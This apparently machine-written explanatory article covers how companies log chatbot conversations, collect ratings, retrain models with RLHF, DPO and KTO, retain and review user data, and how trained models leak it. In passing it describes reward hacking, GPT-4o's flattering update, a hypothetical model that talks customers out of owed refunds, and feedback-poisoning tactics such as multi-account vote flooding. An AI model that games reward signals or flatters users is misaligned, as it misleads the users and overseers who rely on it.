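# Human feedback loops in production AI: logging, human review and retraining

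## From a deployed model's conversations to its next version

A large language model produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Once a company releases a model to the public, as a chatbot or a customer-service assistant, it can log every conversation, and some users say whether an answer was good. Many companies use these logs and reactions to train the model's next version. This cycle is the feedback loop, also known in the industry as a data flywheel. The company logs conversations, collects ratings or reviews of them, and builds a training set. It then retrains, tests and releases the model, and new conversations start the cycle again.

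The practice is older than ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, mostly on requests that customers had typed into earlier versions of the model. OpenAI told those customers in a recurring notice that it could train on what they wrote.

### The loop, stage by stage

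A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that handles 1,000,000 conversations a week. When a customer asks why a refund has not arrived, the assistant looks up the order and the refund policy, then answers. The shop's servers log the exchange, along with the account, the time, the retrieved documents and the model version. The shop's data policy determines how much of this it keeps and for how long.

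Suppose 2% of customers then rate the conversation, 15,000 with a thumbs up and 5,000 with a thumbs down. These deliberate ratings are explicit feedback. Judgements that the shop infers from the other customers' behaviour are implicit feedback. For example, someone who asks the same question three times in different words probably did not get an answer the first time. The shop also pays reviewers to read and grade 4,000 of the unrated conversations, which is called human review.

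That makes 24,000 conversations with a vote or a grade. Before training on them, the shop removes names, addresses and order numbers (de-identification) and throws out records that look wrong, such as duplicates or votes that contradict the conversation. The rental company Airbnb built a loop of this kind for its support staff, and *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automatic filter removed 34.5% of the examples before they reached the model that writes the replies. At that rate, the shop would have about 15,700 examples, or 1.6% of the week's conversations, from which the next version could learn from explicit votes and reviewers' grades.

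Retraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make well-rated kinds of answer more likely. The shop tests the resulting model, called a candidate, before customers see it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the checks for ChatGPT include automatic tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests, and finally a trial on a small number of users, whose votes and usage the company looks at in aggregate. The tests and approvals a candidate must pass are called its launch gate.

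A candidate that passes goes out to customers, often a few at a time. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) lists staged release, privacy constraints and a shortage of user feedback among the lessons from an assistant that serves over 30,000 NVIDIA employees. After release, the log records the new version's answers.

One technical reason to collect ratings repeatedly, instead of gathering one large set, is that a model's typical mistakes change when its weights change, so ratings of an old version's answers lose value. Developers therefore want on-policy data, meaning judgements of answers written by the model in training. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert notes that in practice the term also covers answers from the same family of models, and concedes that the need for such data is poorly documented.

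Airbnb's pilot gives some idea of how much one round of feedback and retraining can improve a model. Forty support agents, working on more than 5,000 real cases, picked the better of two suggested replies, recorded whether they had used it and why, and marked which help documents were relevant or missing. After retraining, a helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713. In direct comparisons, human judges preferred the new model's reply 60% of the time and the old one's 33%. The time between updates fell from three months to weeks. But a model trained on judgements from outside live conversations had already reached 0.691, so more than half of the gain came from using human judgements at all, and the rest from gathering them during real work. The raters were also paid staff with the case open in front of them, so a company that relies on customers' clicks is likely to get noisier data.

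### How judgements change the weights

Developers pre-train a model once, rather than for each turn of the feedback loop. In pre-training, they run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its weights to make each next fragment more probable given what came before. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be useful. Post-training, which uses data from the feedback loop, turns it into an assistant. This phase usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, and then moves on to training on people's judgements.

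The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. The answers they wrote went into a supervised fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst; a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The reinforcement learning itself used a further 31,000 customer prompts, without human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of its predecessor GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but had only been pre-trained.

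Reinforcement learning generates far more answers than 40 people can rate. Developers therefore first train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual assumption, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, connects those numbers to people's choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

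Suppose answer A tells the customer when the refund will arrive and why it is late, and scores 1.5. Answer B apologises and links to a help page, and scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Adding ten points to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference. To train the reward model, developers adjust it to maximise the probability it gives to the choices people actually made.

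Even a trained reward model predicts people's preferences only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose judgements they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a reward model could not have predicted their choices much more accurately.

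The language model then trains to raise its score, with a brake:

maximise E[r(answer)] − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The first term is the average score of the new model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over the new model's answers, where p is an answer's probability under the new model and q is its probability under the reference. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer is three times as likely under the new model as under the reference, log(p/q) is 1.1, and at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.11 points of reward.

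*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why the penalty is needed. A reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those that people rated. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards answers that the reward model scores unreliably, or end up repeating a few high-scoring ones. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the training signal without doing what they wanted the signal to measure.

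The trade-off has an exact solution, which shows how strongly this kind of training can amplify a preference in the ratings. At the optimum, the odds of the model writing A instead of B equal the old odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). If 60% of raters prefer A, its odds rise by half with β = 1 and about 58-fold with β = 0.1. Real training runs may stop short of the optimum, but they shift the odds in the same direction, so a modest majority among the raters can lead the model to write the preferred answer almost every time.

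RLHF is slow and often unstable, partly because the model has to keep writing new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. If the best model's probabilities follow from the rewards, one can work backwards and read the rewards off the probabilities. The reward of an answer is then β log(p/q) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this into the preference formula. For a pair in which people chose A over B, it minimises

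loss = −log σ( β log(p(A)/q(A)) − β log(p(B)/q(B)) )

Training makes A more likely relative to B than it was in the reference model, and the adjustment is largest for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models with up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or beat the older method.

DPO needs pairs, though, and the shop mostly has single votes on single answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for that case. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists who described how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. For an answer y with one vote, the loss is

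loss = w · (1 − σ( s · β · (log(p(y)/q(y)) − z) ))

Here s is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z is a baseline that estimates how far the model has moved from the reference overall. An answer with a thumbs-up has to gain more probability than this baseline, and one with a thumbs-down has to gain less or lose some. The weight w compensates for unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. With the shop's 15,000 thumbs up and 5,000 down, the paper's rule of thumb would give each thumbs-down two to three times the weight of a thumbs-up.

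Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion weights, and that one 7-billion-weight model still did so after they had discarded 90% of the approved answers. This is encouraging for anyone who has collected many votes, but their data came from research datasets built from comparisons, not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in a live product. In one test that kept a single answer per prompt, KTO beat a standard answer 63% of the time and DPO 60%, each plus or minus about four points, so the difference between them is too small to show which is better. KTO's formula also gives almost no influence to examples that are far out of line with what the model currently does. That limits the damage from mistaken clicks, but it may also keep the model from learning from a rare complaint that is right.

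All of these methods are forms of preference tuning, the general name for training on human judgements of answers. Developers seldom rely on users' votes alone. OpenAI combines several signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe as well as whether users like them. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that since about 2024 developers have also relied heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as whether computer code passes its tests. A program could also check the amount of a refund, but it would be harder for it to judge whether the customer felt dismissed, so companies still need people's reactions for questions like that.

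### Retraining, memory and monitoring

A company that "uses your conversations" may be doing any of several things, and users often run them together.

Retraining changes the model's weights, so it affects every user. If a shop retrains its model on one customer's complaint about a curt reply, the next version may write more gently to someone in another country. Deleting the complaint from the log afterwards does not remove its influence from the weights.

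A memory is a note that the software stores for one user. If a customer asks for replies in Spanish, the assistant saves the request and the software inserts it into that customer's later conversations. This doesn't change the model's weights or affect other customers. Once the shop deletes the note, later conversations start without it.

Monitoring means reading logs, manually or with software, to detect abuse or measure quality. By itself, it does not change the model. Outsiders can't tell from the feedback buttons whether a company uses the responses for monitoring or training. Lambert observes that, depending on the application, users' preferences may train future models or only help the company compare its existing ones. Some companies use the same feedback for both. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training and as a measure in pre-launch trials.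 These trials are a weak check on training because any error in the ratings affects both.

Companies can also change every user's conversations without training, by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before each conversation. When an update to the model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night to curb the problem quickly. Restoring the previous weights, which began on the Monday, took about 24 hours. The shop could similarly add a sentence to the system prompt on how to word refunds, or correct a wrong help page that the assistant looks up.

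### Who can change the model

When a model is retrained on its conversations, outsiders write part of the training data, which makes the loop a target. Feedback poisoning means using ratings or conversations to change how the retrained model behaves. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, covers changes to a dataset or its labels. It warns that the resulting weakness may be hard to detect and may stay dormant until a chosen trigger appears. A thumbs-down is one such label, and anyone with an account at the shop can add one.

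Heavy traffic offers the shop little protection against an attacker. Someone who opens 1,000 conversations adds only 0.1% to the week's traffic. But if every one of them ends in a vote, the attacker has cast nearly 5% of all votes, and almost all the votes on a narrow subject that draws only a few dozen genuine ones a week. OpenAI limited InstructGPT's data to 200 prompts per user account, but a cap like that is much less effective against someone who controls fifty accounts than against someone with one.

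An early warning came in March 2016 from Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. Microsoft promoted Tay as getting smarter the more people chatted with it, according to Fortune (2016), but withdrew it within a day after it posted racist abuse. It is unclear how much Tay learned from users. A press report in the AI Incident Database traced many of the worst posts to people telling the bot to repeat after them. Smerity, in the blog post *TayAndYou*, found that others were near-copies of older text and thought Tay might not have learned anything after its launch.

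Private information can also pass from a customer's message to a reviewer, and from the training data into the model's answers to other people. OpenAI filtered personal details out of InstructGPT's training prompts to keep the models from learning them.

The loop also needs governing because people inside the company make choices at every stage that customers never see. They decide which conversations to keep, who may read them, and how to define a good answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from a public document, the Model Spec, and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply it. The definition of a good answer can change within a single project. InstructGPT's contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when they judged answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished models.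 Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim that it represented human values in general. More than 96% of their data was in English.

Someone then decides whether to release the new version. Suppose the shop's new candidate closes more conversations on the first reply and earns more thumbs-up, but also talks more customers out of refunds they were owed. The shop can't see this from the votes, because those customers left satisfied. Whether it releases that version depends on who checks more than the votes before launch, and on whether that person has the authority to stop the release.

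## What is recorded from users, how long it is kept and how it leaks

### What a log record holds

Engineers can do little with a vote unless they also have the conversation it refers to and know which model took part. Companies therefore store these things together. For the shop's late refund, one record might look like this:

| Field | Invented example | Use in the feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
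| Prompt | "Where is my refund for order 48213? I moved to 9 Mill Lane in May." | The kind of question the next version should answer better |
| Answer | The assistant's reply, with the refund policy it looked up | The text that a vote or grade applies to |
| Model version | Release of 3 March | Staff can tell the current model's mistakes from its predecessor's |
| Settings | System prompt, language, reply length | Staff can reproduce the answer |
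| Rating | Thumbs-down, with the comment "useless" | Explicit feedback |
| Later behaviour | Same question again after 40 seconds, then a phone call | Implicit feedback |

The customer typed an address into the prompt, so the shop can't make this record anonymous just by removing the account name.

A general-purpose assistant can collect far more. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in summer 2026, lists prompts, uploaded files, recordings of spoken conversations, the model's intermediate "thinking steps", device identifiers and crash reports. On a phone, it also lists contacts, call and message logs, installed apps and whatever is on the screen. If Gemini operates a remote browser for a user, Google also processes the cookies that keep them logged in to websites. Before storing a location with a chat, Google replaces it with an area of more than three square kilometres with at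 least 1,000 users. But if a user asks for restaurants "near me" and the reply names the town, the stored text still includes that name.

### What votes and behaviour measure

When a customer clicks thumbs-down, the shop learns that they disliked that answer enough to click. Almost no customers vote, and the shop learns nothing from those who don't.

In the shop's earlier figures, three-quarters of the votes were thumbs-up. That would match the true share of satisfied customers only if satisfied and dissatisfied customers were equally likely to vote. Suppose instead that 70% of the 1,000,000 conversations satisfy the customer, that satisfied customers vote 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied ones 2%, and that everyone who votes does so honestly.

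thumbs-up: 700,000 × 0.005 = 3,500

thumbs-down: 300,000 × 0.02 = 6,000

approval: 3,500 / (3,500 + 6,000) ≈ 37%

A manager who looked only at the votes would conclude that the assistant was failing, although seven in ten customers were happy with it. Waiting for more votes would not help, because ten million conversations at the same voting rates would still give 37% positive votes.

In general, the odds of a thumbs-up among the votes equal the true odds of satisfaction, multiplied by the satisfied customers' voting rate and divided by the dissatisfied customers' rate. Here that is 7/3 × 1/4, or 7 to 12. The shop can't work out the two rates from the votes, and they can change for reasons unrelated to the model. If a redesign moved the thumbs-down button into a menu, and dissatisfied customers then voted only 1% of the time, approval would rise to 54% even though the assistant's answers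 were the same.

If reviewers graded 4,000 randomly chosen conversations and judged satisfaction correctly, the shop would know the true share to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Correct judgement is a big assumption, though, because a reviewer reads the conversation but doesn't see whether the refund arrived. The skew is harder to correct for training. A company can give each thumbs-up more weight to balance the totals, but reweighting doesn't add the conversations on which nobody voted.

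Some of these silent users still give implicit feedback. In a code editor, for instance, a programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab and rejects it by typing something else, as Pappu, Porter and colleagues describe in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024). This yields a judgement on almost every suggestion without extra effort from the user. But it only shows whether the programmer took the suggestion, and people also accept code that later turns out to be wrong. The shop has a similar problem with customers who stop writing, since some have their answer and others have given up.

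Follow-up messages look more informative, because people often write what was wrong. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) automatically extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback from chat logs and concluded that training models on them helped. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) re-examined the approach and found that it can also make a model worse.

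Liu and colleagues took conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-chat-1M. People contributed to WildChat in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. A message could contain praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, or asking for something missing. Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback at all, with a kappa of 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

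Feedback was common and mostly negative. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. Feedback was hard to detect automatically. With improved instructions, the language model GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Liu and colleagues then trained two chat models with 7 billion weights each, Vicuna and Mistral. One method, KTO, treated praise and complaints as thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The others used new answers written by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and more demanding ones from WildBench. With WildChat as the source of training data, the scores were:

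| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as votes | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

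The votes carried some signal, since Mistral improved a good deal from a low start. But Vicuna's scores barely changed on the short questions and slipped on the long ones. Training on the prompts that drew complaints beat training on random prompts only for Vicuna on MT-Bench, which suggests that complaints don't reliably mark a model's weak spots. Using the content of the complaints gave the best scores on short questions but lowered Mistral's WildBench score by more than 24 points compared with random prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Most of the improvement on the long questions seems to have come from having a better model write the answers, which a company could do without reading users' complaints.

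Follow-up messages are noisy feedback partly because they can change the request. "Could you label the y-axis?" may be a complaint about a chart or a new request. In the LMSYS data, a reward model scored the chatbot's second attempt above its first in 58% of cases if the complaint counted as part of the request, and in 25% if only the original request counted.

Praise can also mislead. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read them and found users congratulating a model for answering something it should have refused, often to encourage it to go further. A company that automatically turned praise into thumbs-up votes would be training its next model to answer such requests. These experiments used small models and logs from around 2023. Larger models may detect feedback better, but a better detector would still label these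 messages as praise.

### Who may train on a conversation, and how long it stays

Companies generally give businesses more protection than individuals. Personal ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Plus or Pro plan share chats for training by default. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* (November 2026), users can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" without losing their chat history. The opt-out applies to new conversations.

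According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may use chats from consumer accounts to improve its models in four cases: the user has allowed it, has sent feedback, or has joined a programme such as one for trusted testers, or Anthropic has flagged the conversation for a safety review. Flagged chats can help train models for Anthropic's safety team. Google's main control is a setting called Keep Activity. While it is on, Google may train on the user's chats.

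| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | On by default, with an opt-out | If the user allows it, plus chats flagged for safety | While Keep Activity is on |
| What feedback releases | The entire conversation, even after an opt-out | Material the user submits through the feedback button | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with Keep Activity off |
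| Stated retention | Temporary chats up to 30 days | Rated conversations from commercial products up to 5 years | 18 months by default, 72 hours with Keep Activity off, reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| After the user deletes a chat | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Users can request deletion, with limits for training data | Copies that reviewers have already seen remain |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default, except on feedback | Work and school accounts may have separate terms |

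If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training, according to its help centre article *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A page with the same title on OpenAI's main website, updated in March 2026, describes the opt-out but doesn't mention this exception.

If a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. For example, a user might paste in a doctor's letter to ask what it means, then give a soup recipe a thumbs-up forty messages later. That vote allows OpenAI to train on the letter too. The company takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and it has good reason to want some context, because it can't learn from a vote without access to the answer. But the rated answer and the question that prompted it would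 often be enough.

When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploads and material from connected apps. The user could therefore share several unrelated chats from the same day, whereas a ChatGPT user who sends feedback shares only one chat, which may go back months. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

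Opt-outs have exceptions besides ratings. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, even if those users have opted out. Google's Gemini settings do not control whether the company anonymises chats and uses the resulting data to improve its services.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company does not train on commercial customers' conversations unless they send feedback or otherwise allow it. A single employee can trigger this exception by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Anthropic then removes the link to the user and the customer, and stores the entire conversation, including custom styles and model settings, for up to five years. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copied it into the chat. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan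 can switch off the rating buttons for the whole organisation.

OpenAI has the opposite default for developers who use its models through the API. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that the thumbs-down button in its Playground, a page for trying out models, stays hidden until the organisation's owner enables it. Clicking the button lets the user share the conversation so far, including uploaded files. Owners can also choose to share all their traffic, and OpenAI offers some of them free use in return, up to 1 million tokens (fragments of text) a day on its larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. The developer decides whether to share, even when the conversations belong to its customers, but must confirm to OpenAI that it has the necessary permissions.

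Deleting a chat does not always remove the company's copy. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. Google keeps deleted chats that its contractors have reviewed, because those chats are no longer connected to the account. De-identification protects users from the people who read their chats, but it also prevents the company from finding a chat that a user later wants deleted. Anthropic warns that requests concerning its training dataset are complex to carry out and that users' rights over it are limited. Data-protection law also imposes duties on consent and erasure.

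### Chat logs as evidence

Other people may eventually read any stored chat. OpenAI permits authorised staff and service providers to open chats to investigate abuse, help users, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Chats can leak through the contractors who review them. A court can also order the company to hand chats over, and the best-documented case of this began with a lawsuit about newspaper articles.

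The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. Other publishers joined the litigation, and the plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, turned down their request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not committed to doing so. Wang's order of 13 May, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), required the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

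Users who deleted a chat the following week could no longer rely on the 30-day limit. OpenAI fought the order and says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has since restored users' control over their chats.

The two sides also fought over how many chats the publishers' lawyers could see. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI, but the number came down to 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) described these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business, education and API customers. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers and hand over only those, but Wang rejected this. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld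 Wang's orders and dismissed the objection that producing the logs would invade users' privacy.

OpenAI has complied, after first running the chats through software meant to remove or mask personal details. It provides them under controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. This is much safer than publication, but people whose chats have nothing to do with journalism had no say in whether a newspaper's lawyers could open them. OpenAI complains that Wang relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit, so one company's concession can weaken another's legal position.

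In addition to the 20 million, Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the publishers asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that they accused OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it could search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their articles. They say this came out only when an OpenAI employee testified for a second time, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI has said it limits log sharing to protect users, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. If the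 publishers are right, a targeted search might have kept many of those users' chats from being handed over. Wang asked both sides to propose a schedule for further briefs. OpenAI's list of its successes in the case, which runs to the end of October 2026, does not include a rejection of the sanctions request. In early November the court had still not ruled on the central question of whether the training was lawful, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

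### What a trained model can give away

A company can, in principle, find and delete a stored chat. But if it has already trained a model on the chat, some of the text may remain in the model's weights. Researchers count a training example as memorised if they can get the model to reproduce it almost word for word.

In 2024, Pappu and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind measured how much memorisation depends on the training method. They had a model write 6,554 pieces of Python code and put invented personal details into some of them, as file paths such as one to a folder belonging to "MeganCollins". They then trained models on this code in different ways. An example counted as memorised if a trained model reproduced it with at most a tenth of its characters changed and a control model that had not been trained on it failed to produce it. The second condition excludes code that any competent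 model could produce without training on that example.

When the researchers fine-tuned a model directly on the examples, it memorised 17.6% of those without personal details. When they used the examples only to train a reward model, and then trained the language model against its scores, the language model memorised 0.9%. For the invented file paths, the rates were 50% with direct fine-tuning and zero with the reward model. This is probably because the reward model returns a single number for each answer, which can carry little of the text itself.

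Methods without a separate reward model lose this protection, because the language model trains directly on the preferred text. Pappu and colleagues tested one of them, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. Two models trained with IPO memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the ordinary examples, about as many as with direct fine-tuning, but reproduced only 0.6% of the file paths. The IPO tests used different models from the reward-model tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the results give companies a reason to be careful with customers' text in DPO or KTO, which have a similar structure.

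Later training does not reliably remove what a model learned earlier. Of 319 examples that a model had memorised during fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% remained memorised after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model reproduced file paths in 54.8% of its completions. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model left that rate unchanged, while a weak penalty reduced it to 12.6%. The penalty, which helps prevent reward hacking, can therefore also preserve private data from fine-tuning.

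More recent work suggests that tests of this kind can miss a lot. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that models with publicly available weights readily reproduce material from their post-training data, including both questions and answers. Comparing the wording letter by letter would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they found by comparing meaning. In one case, a model produced a maths problem with the same question and solution as a training example but different wrong options. The two problems scored 0.99 for similarity of meaning but only 0.70 for similarity of wording.

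Near-copies of training data are a serious leak for a company whose data is a trade secret. Barbero and colleagues could train another model on the extracted material and recover a meaningful part of the original's performance. For a customer, the seriousness depends on which details are reproduced accurately. If the model returns a customer's complaint with a different phone number, the output reveals the type of complaint but not the number. So the tenfold undercount does not mean that ten times as much personal data leaks. The extraction technique also requires more control over the model's input than users of closed models such as ChatGPT normally have.

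A model can reveal something about its training data without reciting it. In a membership-inference attack, an outsider tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training set. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) cites earlier evidence that preference data can be vulnerable to such attacks with both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. If a company trained a model on complaints about debt collection, an attacker who confirmed that someone's message was among them would learn something about that person.

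An attacker might also try to infer which answer someone preferred. The attacker's success rate can overstate how much the model leaks. If nine in ten people prefer a polite answer to a rude one, an attacker who always guesses "polite" is right 90% of the time without using the model. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore measures only how much training improves the attacker's guesses beyond what public information already allows.

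Training a model on data that contains no personal information can still make it leak more of the personal information it memorized earlier. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested three models that had picked up real email addresses in pre-training from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, which US regulators had made public. They asked the models for 200 addresses that nobody could guess from the person's name. They then rewarded the models for correctly answering 1,052 general factual questions that did not involve email addresses, and asked for the 200 addresses again.

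The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave 31 of the 200 addresses (15.5%) before this training and 74 (37%) after it. The other two models rose from 5% to 13.5% and from 0.5% to 5%. The models produced none of the 100 invented addresses used as a control, so they had not simply become more likely to make things up. Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that practice at recalling obscure facts also made it easier for the models to recall other information they had stored.

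The experiment covers one archive and one kind of personal detail, and the researchers trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. They also rewarded correct facts rather than answers that users liked, so the figures are not a forecast for a loop built on thumbs-up votes. But developers now commonly mix the two kinds of reward. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often after the training as before, and the smallest model showed no sustained decline on a short knowledge test. A company that tested only ability and refusals before launch could therefore approve the leakier model. To catch the change, the company would have to ask both versions for private details it knows were in the training data and compare the answers.

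## How human reviewers grade real conversations

A thumbs-down rarely shows why someone disliked an answer, while a paid reviewer can write down the reasons. However, human review means that strangers read messages that users may have thought only a machine would see.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before the prompts reach them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea people were reading them.

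Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's reviewers see chats only from users who have turned on the relevant setting, and the company removes account identifiers first.

Cox also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. A later lawsuit concerns whether OpenAI told users clearly enough.

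OpenAI says in its help centre that it logs all access to users' content, that authorised staff must first complete security and privacy training, and that it gives outside providers only the content they need. Logging helps the company catch reviewers who look up chats without a reason, but it doesn't limit what they see in their assigned chats, which depends on how the company selects and cleans those chats.

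### From the log to the reviewer's screen

The online shop from the earlier example has 980,000 unrated conversations a week and pays for 4,000 reviews. If it picks the conversations at random, it can estimate how well the assistant does overall. But a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 will turn up about four times, which is too few to learn much from. For training, the shop would add conversations that look like failures, such as those in which a customer repeated a question or demanded a human. It has to keep the two groups apart, because the second group would make the assistant look much worse than it is.

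Users' settings also affect which conversations are selected, because people who opt out of training are missing from the pool. They may well ask about different things from everyone else. Google lets Gemini users stop future reviews for product improvement by turning off Keep Activity, although reviewers may still read their chats for safety reasons.

Software removes identifying details before a reviewer sees the conversation. Ideally, a message about a late refund would reach the reviewer as "Where is my refund for order ACCOUNT NUMBER? I moved to PRIVATE ADDRESS in May." The reviewer can still see that the customer moved, which may explain the problem, without learning where they live.

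OpenAI says Project Lily does this with Privacy Filter, a small model that the company also released to the public in April 2026. The model labels each fragment of text as ordinary or as one of eight kinds of private information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can then replace the labelled passages.

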